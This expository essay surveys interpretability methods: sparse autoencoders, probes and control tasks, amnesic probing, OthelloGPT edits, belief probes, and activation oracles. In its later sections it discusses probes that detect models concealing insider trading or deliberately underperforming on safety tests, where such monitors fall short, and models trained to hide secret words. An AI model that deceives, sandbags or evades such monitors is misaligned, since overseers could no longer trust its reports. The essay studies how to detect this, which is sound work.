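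In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. Suppose that "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have directions of length 1 at right angles. If the autoencoder has one feature for each, both are active at 1 on "short", for a total of 2. But the feature for "short" could point halfway between the two directions and reconstruct the vector alone, with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The reconstruction is equally exact and the penalty on total activation is lower, so training favours a "starts with S" feature that is inactive on "short". For the same reason, training a large dictionary favours a single feature for "blue square" over using "blue" and "square" together.

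Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B. The feature for words beginning with S was inactive at "short", but when they removed the feature for "short", the model's preference for the right first letter fell sharply. Someone who trusted the labels would have concluded that the model had not registered the first letter of "short", when in fact the feature for "short" carried that information. Across many dictionaries, the average rate of absorption reached about 0.35 on spelling tasks, though the figure depends on thresholds they chose. By the same mechanism, a "French city" feature could be inactive at "Paris", and a reader might mistake a gap in the dictionary for an error in the model.

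Leask and colleagues tested whether any size of dictionary gives the right units. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and found that some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary, and it broke many of them down into simpler parts. A feature for "Einstein", for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They therefore advise choosing whatever size suits the task.

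### Different runs, different features

If an autoencoder discovers units that are already in the network, training it again from a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starts, and only 30% of the features appeared in both. Features that appeared in only one run could still be easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another run responded to fragments of longer words.

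In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 46 degrees of each other. Random directions in so large a space are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so two would rarely be that close by chance. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity.

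| How the autoencoder limits active features | Average number active | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Keeps only the largest activations | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the vectors that the reconstruction captures. The design that reconstructed the vectors best had the least stable features, and about 8% of them were still unstable even after training on ten billion tokens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that stability depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder may use at once. About 64% of features were stable with a limit of 64 and about 56% with a limit of 128, but almost none were stable with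 a limit of 256.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, though they differed between runs, lay in much the same subspaces. Any two different directions in a plane can serve as its axes, so two runs may recover the same plane with different axes. When the researchers built artificial data with this structure, the autoencoders recovered the shared plane but not the individual features in it. In such a case, the subspace is a better candidate for the vehicle than any one direction. Unstable features also contributed little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, so the most reproducible features in a dictionary seem to matter most.

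### What reconstruction and readability leave out

Researchers can check a learned dictionary against the true features if they make up the features themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports no complete recovery of a known dictionary in 200 attempts, despite near-perfect reconstruction.

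Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether a feature that people can describe must be one that the autoencoder has discovered. They trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well a description predicts a feature's activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The small gap is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because in one version the directions could turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, so some learning was possible. Shi and colleagues also cite a test on a particular task in which trained dictionaries did clearly better than partly random ones. Still, Gerasimov and colleagues got high description scores even from a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most of its features were unstable when the autoencoder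 training was repeated, a problem that the description scores had not revealed.

The variance that a dictionary fails to explain is a poor guide to what it has missed. Shi and colleagues describe a place in one model where the direction with the most variance had almost no effect on the model's behaviour beyond the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 features for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. A small part of a vector can also have a large effect. In a 2026 report, Gurnee and colleagues isolated the part of a concept's vector most closely tied to the words the model might go on to produce, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this part for the same part of another concept's vector put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Some advantage was likely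 because they chose the part for its connection to words and then tested it on words, but the rest of the vector clearly mattered much less for this task.

### Whose units are they?

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and different ways of dividing a network may likewise suit different purposes. On this view, splitting is a problem only if one expects a single answer. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue instead that a network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. They test an explanation by checking whether the intermediate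 activations it predicts match the model's at every layer, not just whether it gives the same output.

That test rules out explanations that merely fit the output, but it can't show which of two ways of dividing the same vector is right. We can describe (3, 4) as 3 along one axis and 4 along the other, or as 5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are identical. How the later layers read the vector can favor one description over the other. Suppose the only component that reads it has the weights (0.6, 0.8). That component gets 5 from both (3, 4) and (5, 2.5), so its output is the same for both. A researcher who had found a readable label for each axis would report that both features had changed. That might be accurate about the text, but the change would have no effect on the rest of the network.

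People can usefully divide up a network in several ways, but not every unit they can interpret carries content for the network itself. If content requires a consumer, a feature labelled "French city" carries content only if some later component responds differently when the feature changes. People label the feature by looking at the passages that activate it, and those passages can't show whether a later component responds to it.

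## Testing that a state carries information, is used and can be wrong

Suppose that developers further train BERT, a language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Perhaps BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes". In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding uses this invented case to ask what would have to be true of BERT's activations for that explanation to be right. Some state would have to carry information about parts of speech, BERT would have to use that information to judge the sentence, and the state would have to be wrong about "waltzes". Harding turns these conditions into three criteria and describes an experiment for each.

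| Criterion | What it requires | Test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | the state varies with the property | train a probe to predict the property from the state | the probe does the work itself |
| **Use** | the network performs its task with the help of that information | remove or replace the information and see how the output changes | the change disturbs something else |
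| **Misrepresentation** | the state can be wrong about a particular input | correct the state where the network fails and see whether the output improves | the state was right about some other property |

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for theories of representation, whether they stress the producer or the consumer. Because the experimenter chooses the task, the tests can be run without settling whether a model's states are about the world or only about text. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criteria to a chosen task makes claims about representation less general. A state that represents parts of speech when BERT judges grammar might not count as representing them when BERT does something else. This is a real problem for a theory of content, but much less of one for an experimenter who wants to explain a particular mistake.

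### What a probe can show

To test whether BERT's vectors carry information about parts of speech, researchers record the vectors for many words whose parts of speech they already know. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict the part of speech from the vector, then test it on words from new sentences. The information lies in how the vectors vary across inputs, so a single vector carries none by itself. Similarly, Revere could learn nothing from a single lantern unless the sexton would have hung something different in other circumstances.

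A probe's loss sets a lower limit on how much information the vectors carry. If nouns and verbs are equally common, identifying which one a word is takes 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits on new words has removed 0.7 bits of uncertainty, so the vectors carry at least 0.7 bits about the part of speech. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a lower loss. For the same reason, an unsuccessful probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

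A successful probe is weaker evidence than it looks. A word's vector usually identifies the word, so a probe could memorize each word's usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a network's activations preserve its whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

They remedy this by giving the same kind of probe a second task that it can only memorise. In their study of ELMo, an earlier language model, the real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

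| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| **One hidden layer of 1,000 units** | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| **One hidden layer of 10 units** | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes label parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is also very good at learning meaningless labels, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks more interesting. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it made individual words easier to identify.

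*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe relied on. The property may still be present. High selectivity isn't conclusive either. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for being unlike language. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. Part of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from how odd the control task is.

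A good control tests for a shortcut that the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. They compared the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, though they might still be using some other shortcut.

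### Used or merely usable

Even a highly selective linear probe shows only that information is present in a convenient form, not that the system uses it. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who watches a field of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going. Many states in the person's visual system carry information about the direction of some dots, and all of it could help, but perhaps only a few of these states contribute to the judgement. Neuroscientists have good reason to count activity in the visual area MT among those few, because changing that activity changes what monkeys decide. Baker and colleagues say that decoding explains how a system could possibly work, while intervention can show how it actually works.

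Harding's test for use reduces the information a vector carries about one property, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the network does worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, each verb should get about 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its prediction may be worse, but we have probably interfered with tense.

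Both halves of this test are hard to carry out. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them, preferring linear probes that are no larger than necessary. Experimenters also can't check every other property, so they have to choose those that might matter and confirm that probes for them still give nearly the same answers.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried something close to this on BERT.

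1. Train a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the probe reads. If it reads only (0.6, 0.8), the vector (5, 2.5) scores 5 in that direction. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (2, −1.5), which scores 0.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until linear probes do hardly any better than always guessing the commonest answer.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.
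5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions, to see how much damage any removal of that size would do.

Before anything was removed, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly. The figure is so high because the input in this version of the experiment included the words themselves.

| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removing random directions | Word accuracy after removing the property |
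|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of speech (12 types)** | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| **Type of name, such as a person or place** | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| **Whether a phrase starts here** | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| **Grammatical relation** | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

A probe was right 85% of the time about whether a phrase started at a given word, whereas always guessing the more common answer would be right 59% of the time. Yet removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it mattered. Six is a small number, but the phrase example alone shows that we can't infer from a probe's score that a model uses the information.

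Part of speech is the clearest positive result, because removing it harmed BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did. When the researchers restored the parts of speech as extra input and retrained the final stage, accuracy recovered fully. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and removing 738 random directions ruined its predictions too. Restoring the relations raised accuracy only to 73.8%, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

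The finding about phrases also has limits. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last. When they repeated the experiment with the words hidden, which is closer to how BERT learned, removing the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than removing random directions did. As Harding notes, the method removes only what linear probes can find. A more flexible probe can still recover some of the information, and later layers might too.

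### Correcting a mistake

To test the third criterion, Harding proposes changing the vector for "waltzes" until probes classify it as a noun, while keeping the outputs of probes for other properties the same. If BERT wrongly rejected the sentence because of this state, it should now assign a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical. If the probability doesn't rise, the mistake probably has another cause. BERT may also have no information about parts of speech at that layer, in which case the state doesn't represent the word's part of speech and so can't misrepresent it.

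Measuring information can't reveal this kind of error. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who puts on glasses with prisms that reverse the image and reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, but the reaching doesn't match that information. Baker and colleagues also distinguish misrepresentation from misuse, in which a state is correct but a later process uses it badly. Harding's test helps to separate the two, since correcting a state that was already right should change nothing.

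A common shortcut is to transplant a vector from another sentence in which "waltzes" is obviously a noun. Harding objects that this assumes the model represents the word correctly in that sentence. A model may misrepresent a word whose role is obvious to people, and researchers often study models precisely because the models fail on inputs that people find easy.

*Representation in large language models* rejects the third criterion partly because a representation that is mostly inaccurate can still support reliable success. A frog whose "fly" state is false four times in five can still live on the flies it catches. This is a good reason not to judge a state by its average accuracy. But correcting the state on one occasion when there was no fly would still save the frog some effort, so the test can work for a single case.

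The test needs some prior view of what the state represents. If a state for "noun" always occurred with some other property in training, correcting one will tend to change the other. Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which property the state represents if experimenters can't separate the two. This is a version of the disjunction problem, and improving the output by correcting the state doesn't solve it.

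### The network that learned Othello

All three tests are difficult to try on language because people disagree about what a model should represent. In the board game Othello, the state of the board is never in doubt. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

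Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, with eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. The network received only lists of these squares and learned to predict the next one. Nothing in its input mentioned a board, colours or rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a copy on data that left out every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so the network can't have been repeating memorised games.

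To test whether the network's states carry information about the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer of the trained network. The same kind of probe got about a quarter wrong when the network had random weights, so it was not simply working out the board from the moves. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong even in the trained network, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not encode the board linearly.

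*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that earlier researchers had probed for the wrong property. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white were about 75% accurate, but accuracy rose to 99.6% when the probes were trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours").

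The choice of labels matters so much because a linear probe can add numbers but can't multiply them. If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 stands for Black's turn and −1 for White's, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black and −1 for white. On White's turn, for example, a disc that is "yours" gives −1 × −1 = +1, so it is black. The earlier probe, which had a hidden layer, was probably doing this multiplication itself. Its success was good evidence that the network tracked the board, but it gave a misleading picture of how. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching players each turn, which fits a code based on whose disc it is.

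**Use.** Li and colleagues then edited the network's state in the middle of a game. They adjusted the vector until their probe's output showed a single disc with its colour changed, and made the same adjustment in several layers in turn, because later layers partly undid a change made in only one. If the edited board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight highest-ranked moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

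The linear code makes the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, which brought the average down to 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" made the network treat an occupied square as vacant, with an average of 0.02 errors.

The network apparently uses its board alongside some shortcuts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises this work as showing that the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. A simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal. Edits still worked in these positions, though, with an average of 0.11 errors.

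After an edit, the network has a state for "mine" on a square that holds the opponent's disc, and it chooses moves that would be legal if the state were true. So the state can misrepresent the board, and the later layers still use it when it does. Harding's test requires a more natural error. We would look for a game in which the unedited network favours an illegal move, check whether its state for a relevant square is wrong, correct that state, and see whether the illegal move disappears. There are mistakes to study, since Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises through the game, reaching 7.1% near the end. They could also detect illegal moves in the activations, but they left causal tests to later work.

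The evidence is weaker for a second network, which Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 games from human tournaments. Its first choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, though the best probes identified about 90% of squares correctly. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and others found that this network could treat the same board differently depending on the moves that had led to it. When the experimenters replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A probe can therefore recover the board from a network that doesn't use it consistently. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, all learned the layout of the board from Othello games. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one design, but it doesn't show that the models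 all use the board the same way.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit to a state can make a network do something it never does on its own, so a change in output does not prove that the network normally uses that state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network, and a version with three hidden units is easy to check by hand.

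- Unit 1 copies the input, but nothing reads it.
- Unit 2 is always 0, although the output would respond to it if it changed.
- Unit 3 copies the input, and the output reads it.

Suppose a network's output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. An input of 1 sets its three units to (1, 0, 1) and gives an output of 1, while an input of 5 sets them to (5, 0, 5) and gives an output of 5. Unit 2 is 0 in both cases, so the output comes entirely from unit 3.

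Now suppose that an experimenter runs the network on 1 and transplants part of its state from the run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The runs differ by 4 on unit 1 and by 0 on unit 2, so the transplant adds 2 to each. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changed because the difference in unit 1, which nothing reads, activated unit 2, which was dormant. Unit 3 hasn't changed. The result therefore falsely suggests that the experimenter has found the direction that carries the input to the output.

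The experimenter can expose the trick with two checks. The first is to transplant all of units 1 and 2, which gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. The second is to drop the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output. That leaves only unit 2, which has the same value in both runs, so the transplant changes nothing.

The same thing can happen in a real language model. Makelov and colleagues studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They found that transplanting one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But transplanting the layer's whole output increased that preference by 8%, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out. It would be strange for part of a layer's output to carry the name if the whole output does not.

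Wu and others replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. That may be right in some cases, since a pathway that is inactive on one set of prompts could be active on another, but the experimenter then needs to find prompts on which the network uses it. *Whose Effect Is It?* adds that even the direction Makelov and colleagues regarded as genuine had a larger effect than transplanting the whole state. Experimenters also can't rule out the problem by keeping their edits small, because a transplant along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs.

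The Othello edits seem fairly safe from this objection. Nanda and colleagues found their directions by predicting what was on the board, without searching for ones that would change the moves. The edits also produced nearly the right set of legal moves for a thousand different positions. A dormant pathway could do that only if it contained much of the same knowledge of the game.

A related problem arises when researchers claim that a network carries out a whole algorithm. To test the claim, they map the network's states to the algorithm's variables, swap a variable's value between two runs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network fits any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also found that, with flexible maps, language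 models with random weights passed the swapping test perfectly on a task they can't perform, choosing between two names.

Hewitt and Liang found the same difficulty with probes, since the map can itself supply what researchers credit to the network. Interventions have this problem too, so a successful swap is evidence about the network only if there is an independent reason to restrict the map, such as evidence that later layers read their input linearly. The code for "mine" and "yours" is persuasive partly because it is too simple to contain much knowledge of Othello.

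### Looking for a model's beliefs

If researchers could find the state that records what a model takes to be true, they could compare it with what the model writes and catch it lying. They would need to identify the model's attitude to a proposition as well as the proposition itself. Chalmers notes that the same proposition can be the object of a belief, a goal or a supposition, and a model that expects a war is very different from one that aims to bring it about. He also distinguishes currently active beliefs from those that are only stored. In a network, the stored beliefs would be in the weights, so a probe that reads activations couldn't find them.

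Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two methods of finding beliefs. In one, due to Azaria and Mitchell, researchers train a probe on statements that they have labelled true or false. The other, due to Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation and looks for a probe that gives them probabilities p and q with a low value of

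(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is decisive. For example, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Both methods failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, probes that did well on ordinary statements did badly on similar statements containing "not". Negating a statement reverses whether it is true, so these probes must have been tracking something that only correlated with truth in the statements they were trained on. The second method also has a problem that more data wouldn't solve. Its formula picks out a property that belongs to exactly one of a statement and its negation, and "most people would agree with this" often fits that description as well as truth does. If most texts wrongly placed the imaginary Swiss town of Montval in France, a probe of this kind might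 classify "Montval is in France" as true.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a belief-like state should be reasonably accurate, be coherent (for example, across a statement and its negation), work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model. Accuracy and use correspond roughly to Harding's first two criteria. Coherence and uniformity are additional requirements suited to beliefs in particular, since a state that tracked truth only for statements about cities would be closer to a fact about cities than to a belief. The accuracy standard can't be too strict, because it has to allow for false beliefs.

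Probes for deception have since done much better. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

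Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this too weak for a robust defence, and a calculation helps show why. Suppose one response in a thousand is deceptive. Among 100,000 responses, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive ones will flag 95 of those 100, along with about 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Fewer than one in ten flagged responses would be deceptive. Later in 2025, *Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar and colleagues, collected many kinds of lies from four models and found that existing detectors, including probes, consistently missed some kinds. The detectors did worst when nothing in the conversation showed that the model was lying.

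These results are good evidence that the states carry information about something connected with deception, but it is harder to say what. Deceptive answers often come with instructions to deceive, a suspicious subject or an unusual tone, and a probe could be detecting any of these. To label an answer as a lie, researchers also need to know what the model believes, which is what they hoped to learn from the probe. Williams and colleagues therefore leave open whether current models have the kinds of states that lying requires.

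An intervention could help distinguish a belief from a state that only determines what the model is about to write. Suppose we find a state that seems to record that Lyon is in France, and we reverse it. If the state works as a belief, a model trying to be honest should now deny that Lyon is in France, and a model trying to lie should affirm it. Reversing a state that merely favours the word "France" would push both answers in the same direction.

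## Putting an internal state into words: descriptions by other models and self-reports

A probe can only find a property that somebody has thought to look for. Researchers have therefore started asking language models to describe internal states in words, which can reveal properties nobody expected. But the model writing the description is a new reader of the state, and nothing shaped the state to inform that model.

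Suppose a British deserter also sees the single lantern in the church tower. He knows that only one regiment is fit to march overland, so he can work out which regiment is coming and who commands it. The lantern means none of this to Revere, who only has to prepare for a land attack. The deserter is using the lantern as a cue, and what he learns from it depends on what he already knows.

In the same way, a language model that reads another model's vector at "Lyon" might write "a French city known for silk". The vector might contain information about silk that later layers use, or it might contain that information without anything using it. The describing model might also have added silk from its own knowledge of Lyon when the vector contains nothing about it. Silk is a candidate for what the state means to the network only in the first case. Interventions can separate the first case from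 the second, but the third needs separate checks.

### Labelling features from the passages that activate them

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels.

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model some of the passages that activate the feature, and ask for a short description.
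3. Score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activation in other passages.

The labelling model needs no special training and receives only text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the longest stage of work with sparse autoencoders and the point where it becomes less reliable.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), which uses a related method, reports a feature with the description "Responds specifically to the token 'How'". Its activation is 4.3 in "Q:How to change the trigonometric identity", 3.2 in "How do we promote your campaign?" and 2.0 in "How make autoscroll". The description is correct, but it doesn't explain why the feature is about twice as active in the first question as in the last.

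A label can also describe what a model is doing when a state is active, rather than what the state is about. Chalmers discusses a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did much of the interpreting. One feature, labeled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters someone. But a model could flatter people without having any concept of flattery, so the feature may not be about flattery.

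A good prediction score shows that a label summarises the inputs well, but the labeller and the network may share a mistake. If both were trained on texts that put the Swiss town of Montval in France, the labeller will write "French towns" even when the passages include Montval. The label will predict the feature's activity perfectly, so the score will not reveal that the state is wrong about Montval.

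### Training a model to answer questions about activations

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, a method in which the describing model receives activations instead of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers train this model.

1. A commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some property, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. It also writes a question about that property and the correct answer.
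2. The target model processes the prompt, and the researchers record its vectors.
3. The describing model receives the vectors and the question, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct answer more likely.

The answers come from the prompt, so a describer could do well by recovering the prompt from the vectors and answering from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether describers do anything more. On questions from earlier research, such as what a country's currency is, a LatentQA describer for Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time, as was an ordinary copy of Llama that saw the text but no activations. Success on these questions is therefore not evidence that the describer has learned anything from the target's states beyond what the text said.

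The researchers then trained a target model on biographies of fictional people, so that only the target had been trained on the answers. When each person's details fitted the stereotypes associated with their name, the describer identified their country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, this fell to 3%, and the describer's answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the ones the target had learned. With wholly invented names and details, the describer scored zero.

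In another experiment, the describer had learned the invented biographies but the target had not. A faithful describer would have had nothing to report, but this one gave answers that matched the biographies between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses from a short list of possibilities. For the rest, the describer used the name to recall what it had already learned.

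Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on about a million more varied examples. Besides the LatentQA questions, these included yes-or-no questions about a text and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. Each oracle is a further-trained copy of the target model. To give it a vector v, the researchers put a placeholder in its prompt and change the oracle's own vector h at that position to

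h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), the formula rescales it to length 5, which gives (0, 5), and adds it to h to get (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's vector but not its length.

The most informative tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models hinted at a secret word without stating it. The oracle couldn't look up the word, because it was not in the input and the oracle had never encountered these versions of the model. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internal states. On people with shuffled details, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So some of what oracles report comes from the target. But Karvonen and colleagues warn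 that oracles often answer when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training questions to make shortcuts less useful. They used a separate model to split the target's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. It selected questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations there. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, and the score for avoiding invented details rose from 69% to 85%.

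They also recommend asking an oracle the same question several times. On the secret-word task, its answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers given in at least eight of ten attempts, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. In a thousand cases, this would leave about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 and 534. The check works only if an oracle's wrong guesses vary, because a wrong answer repeated in eight of ten attempts would also be kept.

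If an oracle doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that the state lacks it. Oracles for one family of models often answered "No" regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy, one of them was right only half the time, yet the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases fairly well (AUROC 0.83). *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes further blind spots, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether an oracle can put it into words.

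### Descriptions that must rebuild the state

A question can suggest its own answer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which describes a method that needs neither questions nor correct answers. The method trains two models together.

1. A describer receives a single vector h from the target and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
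2. A reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training rewards the describer when the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² is small, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

Both models begin as copies of the target and train first on summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. At this stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the vectors, which rises to 60–80% by the end of the main training.

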